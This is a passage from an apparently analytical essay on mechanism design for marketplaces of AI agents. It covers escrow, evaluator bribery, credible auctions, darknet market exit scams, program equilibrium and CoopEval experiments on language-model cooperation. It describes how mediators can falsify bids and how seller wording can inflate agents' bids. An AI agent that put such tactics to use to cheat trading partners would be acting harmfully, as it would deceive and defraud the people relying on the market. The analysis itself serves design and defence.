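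A stake can reverse the second result. Suppose the agent must stake 20% of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs it 2% of the stake each period. Cheating then nets 50% of the business handled, while lifetime fees, minus the cost of tying up the stake, are worth 56%. But if tying up the money is too expensive, a larger stake can make honest work less attractive relative to cheating.

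Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity generally deters cheating better than lowering its rating, because an agent that keeps its identity also keeps part of its record. This works only if new identities attract little business. If an agent can buy a high score for a few cents, its new identity can look established almost at once.

### Operators that leave with the money

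A platform that holds its users' deposits faces a similar choice. Suppose it charges a 5% fee and holds each payment for 14 days. It would take 280 days to earn as much in fees as the operator could steal at once, which is 14 days' worth of payments. As the platform grows, the 280 days stay the same, but the operator can steal a larger sum.

Operators of illegal online markets have repeatedly stolen the money they held for users. In March 2015, Evolution, a large market with a reputation for reliability, stopped withdrawals, blamed technical problems, and then disappeared with about $12 million of its users' bitcoin. In April 2019, according to US prosecutors, the three administrators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million from its escrow and user accounts. One of its moderators then demanded money from customers who had sent personal details in unencrypted messages, and threatened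 to expose those who didn't pay. An intermediary that handles disputes can misuse what it learns as well as the money it holds.

German police arrested Wall Street Market's three administrators within weeks, but customers who had bought drugs could hardly sue for their deposits. Users of an agent platform with an anonymous operator would have little more protection, even if their trade was legal. A smart contract helps only if the operator cannot replace it or withdraw the funds.

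### Rules an operator cannot bend unseen

An operator can also cheat a little on every deal and stay in business. Suppose three clients bid 60, 80 and 100 for one slot on a server, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The winner should pay 80, but the operator can claim that the second-highest bid was 99, and the winner can't check because it never sees the other bids.

In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if the operator cannot gain by breaking its rules in a way that each participant, from what it has seen, could mistake for an honest result. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible because the winner knows exactly what it should pay. An ascending auction is also credible, because if the operator invents rival bids to push the price up, the real bidder may drop out and leave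 the operator with no sale.

A first-price auction has the drawback that bidders do best by bidding less than their true value, by an amount that depends on what they expect others to bid. An ascending auction makes honest bidding a dominant strategy but takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can at once be credible, make honest bidding a dominant strategy and finish in a single round of sealed bids.

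The same test reveals a weakness in the sealed offers described earlier. In the dataset job, the client bids about 117 and the provider asks for 90, so they should trade at about 103. A dishonest mediator could tell the client that the provider asked for 117, and tell the provider that the client bid 90. It would then collect 117, pay out 90 and keep 27, and each side would have seen only what an honest mediator could also have told it.

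Paying through one contract that both sides can read would prevent this, because the provider would see what the client paid. But a mediator bribed by the provider could still set the price at 117 instead of 103. If the mediator posts a price, it has no private reports to falsify, though it can still choose a price that favours one side. If the client instead pays its own bid and the provider receives its own asking price, each can check its own amount, and the mediator openly keeps the difference. But both sides would then have more reason to misstate their limits.

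Cryptography can loosen the limit that Akbarpour and Li found. Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2020 that, for some distributions of the bidders' values, a two-round auction can be credible and also make honest bidding each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. Bidders first submit their bids in a locked form, with deposits, and then reveal them. An operator that has added fake bids must either reveal them and risk winning its own item, or forfeit the deposits.

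An operator may be able to profit without breaking the rules. Sun and colleagues consider an auction in which the seller's wording can make every agent bid 10 more than it otherwise would. In the server example, the order of the bids doesn't change, but the winner pays 90 instead of 80. If the messages raised every bid by 25, the winner would pay 105 for a slot it values at 100. An agent can protect itself by fixing its bid before it reads the seller's messages. The size of the effect on real agents' bids is an assumption of the model.

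### What each defence costs

**Random assignment.** Participants in the forum discussion suggest drawing evaluators at random from accounts that have put down a stake, with better odds for larger stakes. This prevents a client from appointing itself and a provider from relying on getting its own evaluator. But one team's test version makes the draw when the client funds the job, before the provider submits any work, so a provider that secretly holds 10% of the pool's stake can wait for the draw and skip the work only when its own evaluator is chosen. It earns 100 on the tenth of its jobs where it skips the work and 40 on the rest, with no risk of rejection.

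If the draw comes after submission, the provider has to decide what to submit without knowing who will judge it. Submitting an empty file then earns it 10 on average, and honest work is better unless the provider holds more than 40% of the stake. Drawing three evaluators and taking a majority vote cuts the 10% holder's chance of controlling the verdict to 2.8%, but triples the fees. Random selection also prevents the client from choosing a specialist, so honest mistakes may become more common. Either party can still bribe an evaluator once the blockchain shows who will judge the job.

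Under **split custody**, the client, the provider and an arbitrator each hold one key to the escrow, and moving the money takes any two, so no one can take the deposits alone. This adds little overhead beyond managing the keys, but it doesn't protect against bribery, because the arbitrator and one corrupt party together hold enough keys to take the money. If the arbitrator disappears, the money stays locked until the client and provider agree.

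An appeal makes a false verdict more likely to be discovered. If it raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, the *S* + *V* needed to deter a bribe of 100 falls from 200 to about 111. ERC-8183 treats a rejection as final, but one proposal in its forum discussion would let three reviewers compare the input, the agent's program and the output, and decide by majority. The contract would have to hold the money until the appeal ended. With appeals, whoever decides last becomes the target for capture. UMA's token vote, for example, was the second stage, after the challenge.

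**Stakes.** Locking up a stake of 200 for two weeks costs an evaluator about 38 cents if the money could have earned 5% a year. Wrongful penalties can cost far more. If the system mistakenly takes an honest evaluator's stake in 5% of jobs, the evaluator loses an average of 10 per job and has to charge at least that much, a tenth of the dataset's price. Sun and colleagues warn that punishing false approvals but not false rejections may also encourage evaluators to reject good work.

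**Open logs.** Publishing each verdict together with the evidence lets outsiders check it, which raises *q* for every evaluator. But the evidence may include the dataset the client paid for, or the price limits both sides wanted to keep secret. Public votes also give a briber proof that a juror voted as agreed. Buterin's proposed remedy, a voting system called MACI, lets jurors secretly cancel a vote they have shown to a briber, so the briber can't tell which votes count. The system's operator can still read every vote, so jurors have to trust the operator not to work with the briber.

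## Whether a mediator spares agents from modelling each other

An agent that deals with a stranger usually has to predict what the stranger will do, which takes effort and often goes wrong. A third party can make some of these predictions unnecessary, but the agent then has to predict what the third party will do.

### What an agent may need to predict

In the dataset job, the client might want to know whether the provider will deliver, what the work costs the provider, and what the provider will do next. The client might also want to know what the provider expects the client to do. Those expectations are the hardest to work out because they depend on what the provider thinks the client believes about the provider, and so on without end.

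| What the client would otherwise predict | Third party that removes the need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the provider will deliver | Escrow with an accurate evaluator | The client gets its 100 back if nothing arrives |
| The provider's cost | A mediator that posts a price | The client only has to compare the price with 150 |
| The provider's next move | A contract with a large enough penalty | Paying is the client's best choice whatever the provider does |
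| What the provider expects of the client | Any rule that gives both sides a dominant strategy | The provider's best choice does not depend on what it expects |

A mediator that only gives advice spares agents less of the work of modelling each other. If it advises one agent to yield and the other to insist, the first will yield only if it expects the second to follow the advice.

### Rules that work whatever the agents believe

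The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory is useful for analysing trading rules that everybody knows, but weaker when it assumes that traders also know each other's probability estimates. His argument led to what economists now call the Wilson doctrine, the advice to design mechanisms that don't rely on such knowledge. Sealed offers don't follow this advice, because each side has to know the range of the other's possible limits.

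Bergemann and Morris (2005) turned the doctrine into a mathematical question in *Robust Mechanism Design*. They allowed agents to have any beliefs about each other, including beliefs about beliefs, and asked whether a designer who can achieve a goal for every such set of beliefs can also achieve it with a mechanism in which beliefs don't matter. In such a mechanism, honest reporting is best for each agent whatever the others' private information, as long as the others are honest too. When each agent knows its own value, as in the dataset job, honesty is therefore a dominant strategy.

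They found that the answer is yes if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of private information, or if payments are unrestricted. But it can be no if payments must balance, as when the provider receives exactly what the client pays. A designer that would accept any of several outcomes may then achieve more by letting the agents' beliefs influence the result.

### Rules whose logic is easy to see

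A dominant strategy saves an agent from modelling others only if the agent recognises it. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy both in an ascending auction and in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In 1987, John Kagel and colleagues had people bid in one format or the other 30 times in a row, for a prize whose cash value they knew. The price was what honest bidding would produce in 76% of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20% of the sealed ones, as Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

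*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) had already offered an explanation. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where it first departs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. In the ascending auction, a bidder that values an item at 40 and sees a price of 30 gets nothing by leaving and can't do worse by staying until 40. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of 40 may win nothing, while a bid of 50 may win the item at a low price. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see that the higher one is still a mistake.

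The table shows this test applied to the client in the dataset job, assuming that escrow protects any payment at a posted price and that the penalties can always be collected.

| Client's choice | Worst result | Best result of the alternative | Obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a posted price of 100 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Pay, with a breach penalty of 110 | 10 | 40 | No |
| Pay, with a breach penalty of 125 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
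| Delegate to the mediator that acts for both sides | 0 | 150 | No |

Raising the penalty from 110 to 125 therefore makes the best choice easier to see but doesn't change it. No mediator's plan can make delegation easier to recognise as the best choice in this way, because a client that refuses to pay could still meet a provider that delivers anyway.

In Li's experiment, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obvious, even after five rounds with feedback. Language models may fail differently from people. In *CoopEval*, GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but then chose at random, and an easier rule might not have prevented this.

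### What simplicity costs

In the uniform example, sealed offers achieve 84% of the possible gains and the best posted price achieves 75%. The posted price spares the agents from forming beliefs, but it achieves about nine percentage points less of the possible gains, or about 3 less per job when values and costs range from 0 to 200.

But the 84% holds only if both sides play the equilibrium exactly. For every extra 1 by which each side misstates its limit, the value has to exceed the cost by another 3 before they can make a deal. If each side misstates its limit by about 5 more than the equilibrium prescribes (the provider asks for 95 instead of 90, and the client bids 112 instead of 117), sealed offers do no better on average than a posted price.

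In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Jiangtao Li (2018) study mechanisms that limit how much agents must model each other. They call a mechanism strategically simple if an agent can choose well by considering only what the others want and assuming that they are rational, without considering what they believe. Every mechanism with dominant strategies qualifies, but sealed offers do not, because each side's best offer depends on its beliefs about the other side's beliefs, and so on without end.

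In one of Börgers and Li's examples, the mediator sets a maximum price, the provider proposes a price no higher than that, and the client accepts or refuses. The client has a dominant strategy, and the provider only has to estimate how much the client values the work. They prove that, for a single buyer and seller, the strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one side proposes terms within the mediator's limits and the other accepts or refuses.

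Suppose the client values the dataset at 90. The provider, whose cost is 60, thinks the client's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100. A posted price of 100 produces no deal. If the price is instead capped at 100, the provider does best by asking for 80, and the client accepts.

A cap is less useful when the provider knows nothing specific about the client. In the uniform example, any cap from 100 to 200 yields 75% of the possible gains, the same as the best posted price. A cap still protects against a mediator that sets the price too high, since a posted price of 150 would yield only 56%. But this protection comes at the client's expense. With a cap of 150, a provider with a cost of 60 asks for 130, so a client with a value of 150 gains only 20.

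### Agents that read each other's code

The opposite approach is to let agents predict each other accurately. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz, who also helped develop the theory of mediators, proposed program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching.

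*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, and that smart contracts on Ethereum can already inspect each other. But agents that cooperate only with identical code are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such agents would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. It describes more robust programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will.

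Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and responds to what it does. If that probability is 10%, two such programs finish after ten steps on average. With three players, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones, so the number can grow without limit. A shared source of random numbers can prevent this, and a third party could supply one.

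A mediator needs much less information than agents that have to model each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only needs to know who has delegated. Another agent could not predict what a language model will do by reading its billions of parameters, and reading its instructions might reveal that its owner would pay up to 150. In Erdogan and colleagues' six-message negotiations, revealing both sides' exact limits, rather than only that a deal was possible, raised GPT-6 Sol's score for balanced agreements from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

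Reading each other's code does not ensure that agents cooperate either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that two programs that ignore each other and always play the original game's equilibrium actions are still in equilibrium. Two such programs would both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

A third party could instead tell agents how similarly they tend to decide, so that each could use its own choice to predict the other's. Tewolde reports that language models generally cooperated more when they received a higher similarity score. But arbitrary scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful evaluation, and the models overestimated how similar they were to other models. An agent that relies on such a score has to trust whoever calculated it.

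### What agents still have to predict

In *CoopEval*'s trust game, an investor has to predict what the other player will do before it can decide whether to delegate to a mediator. Suppose the mediator invests and shares the returns if both players delegate, but doesn't invest if only the investor delegates. If the other player shares without delegating, the investor gets 10 by investing directly and only 6 by delegating. If the mediator did invest when only the investor delegated, the investor would be left with 0 instead of 4 if the other player kept everything. Tewolde and colleagues note that no mediator of the kind they tested can make delegation weakly dominant in this game or in the traveller's dilemma.

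Agents with a mediator still have to predict which equilibrium the others will play, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism in *CoopEval*. The paper also tests a stag hunt, in which an agent does best by cooperating if the other agent cooperates too, so the main difficulty is predicting what the other will do. The best possible score in this game was 5.

| Mechanism | Average score in the stag hunt |
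|---|---|
| None | 3.67 |
| Contracts | 4.33 |
| Mediation | 4.71 |
| Repetition | 4.79 |
| Reputation, full histories | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 4.96 |

Reputation, the least effective mechanism in the four social dilemmas, did best here. Qwen scored no better with contracts than with no mechanism, although a contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. The averages for reputation, repetition and mediation are too close to rank the three with confidence, but they show that a partner's record can help when an agent has to predict what the partner will do.

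Agents that vote on a mediator's design usually have to guess how the others will vote. This is because, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only voting rules for three or more options that give every voter a dominant strategy let one voter decide. Börgers and Li show that agents need to guess less if one of them picks two options and the rest choose between them by majority, because only the first agent then needs a view of what the others want.

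Other procedures that look simple can require agents to model each other much more. If three agents each strike one design in turn from a list of four, the first has to consider what the second believes about the others' beliefs. Skipping the vote would not remove the need for this modelling. Tewolde and colleagues decided against letting agents choose freely among all the proposed mediators, because agents facing several similar designs might not settle on the same one.

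Li warns that dominant strategies often disappear if agents can pay or harm each other after the mechanism ends. Suppose the mediator posts a price of 100 and the client values the dataset at 90. The client should refuse. But if the provider privately promises to return 20 afterwards, a client that accepts gains 10 if the provider keeps its word and loses 10 if it doesn't. The client should then accept only if it thinks the provider is at least 50% likely to pay, so it again has to judge the provider's honesty.

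### Predicting the mediator

Suppose the client thinks the provider will deliver with probability *h*. If the client pays the provider directly, it breaks even only if *h* is at least two thirds. If it pays through escrow, the break-even value of *h* depends on *b*, the probability that the evaluator approves a job when the provider has delivered nothing of value. Assume the evaluator always approves good work.

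1. If the provider delivers, the client gains 50.
2. If it doesn't, the client loses 100 with probability *b* and otherwise gets its money back.
3. The client therefore breaks even if *h* is at least 2*b*/(1 + 2*b*).

| Chance that the evaluator approves bad work (*b*) | Chance of delivery the client needs (*h*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | Any |
| 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 100% | 67% |

An evaluator that the provider controls approves everything, so it gives the client no more protection than paying the provider directly. With a good evaluator, the client needs only a rough idea of the provider's honesty, but it has to know that the evaluator is good.

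This exchange is often worthwhile, because a client that hires 1,000 providers through one evaluator can learn about the evaluator from every job, while it may meet each provider only once. But if the client misjudges the evaluator, the mistake affects all 1,000 jobs.

A mediator's description of its rules may also be wrong. Li notes that the programme that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs once mistakenly claimed that applicants did best by stating their true preferences, and that Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions. Even after the matching programme adopted rules that made its claim true for practical purposes, 17% of applicants in one survey said they had not submitted their true ranking. Li also cites work showing that a designer may profit from rules that confuse unsophisticated participants. A simple rule reduces the need to trust the designer,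 because participants can check that honesty is their best strategy.

Li proves a precise version of this argument for a mediator that can make each agent only those promises that the agent could catch it breaking. The outcomes such a mediator can reliably produce are exactly those that obviously dominant strategies can produce. An agent using such a mechanism doesn't need to know what the mediator tells the other agents or whether they exist.

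The US government used such a mechanism to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations, as part of a spectrum auction completed in 2017. It made each station a series of falling offers, and the station could leave at any time and keep its rights. Software decided which offers to make by checking for interference among up to 3,000 stations, subject to 2.7 million restrictions on which of them could share a channel. Most stations could not have checked those calculations, but they didn't need to, because each did best by staying until the offer fell below what its rights were worth to it.

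### What the models reasoned about

*CoopEval* offers some evidence on whether language models think less about each other when they have a mediator. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in the reasoning that agents wrote before acting. Agents considered uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. Attempts to influence other players and judgements about whether to trust them were common under repetition and reputation, but barely present under mediation and contracts.

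This is consistent with mediators and contracts reducing the need to model others. But the counts for mediation and contracts cover only the final decision, after the agents had chosen a mediator or signed a contract. They leave out the proposals and votes, when agents have most reason to think about each other. The instructions also differed, because agents under reputation received a list of their partners' past games, which encourages comments about those partners. And GPT-5.2 classified the reasoning with the mechanism visible, so expectations about each mechanism may have influenced the counts.

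Written reasoning also doesn't show what caused a decision. A model may rely on a prediction it never writes down, or write a sound argument and then act against it, as GPT-4o did. A model that doesn't mention the other player may not need to, or may have overlooked something important. GPT-5.2 was among the models least likely to discuss uncertainty about others or ways to influence them, which the researchers interpret as a weakness. A better test would vary the information agents have about their partner and measure how much their choices change in response, with and without a mediator.

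### When the burden shrinks, moves or grows

Agents are spared the most modelling when a program can check the work, escrow holds the money and the price is fixed in advance. The client then compares the price of 100 with its value of 150, and the provider compares the price with its cost of 60. In the uniform example, a fixed price is better than sealed offers if sealed offers would lead the two agents to spend more than about 3 per job in total predicting each other, even if their predictions were perfect. For a job worth a few cents, a single call to a large model could cost more than the whole gain.

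When somebody has to judge the work, each agent mostly has to model the evaluator instead of the other agent. This helps if the evaluator has a long record that is hard to fake, or a large enough stake. If the evaluator is as new and anonymous as the provider, the client still has to trust a stranger and also pays a fee.

Agents may have to model each other more when they also have to choose the mediator. Suppose two mediators offer the same plan for the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. If each agent picks a mediator at random, they choose the same one only half the time. Otherwise, only one agent has delegated to each mediator, so both mediators defect, and the average payoff is 1.5. To average 2, each agent has to predict which mediator the other will use, unless the mediators share information about who has delegated or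 a platform chooses one mediator for everyone.
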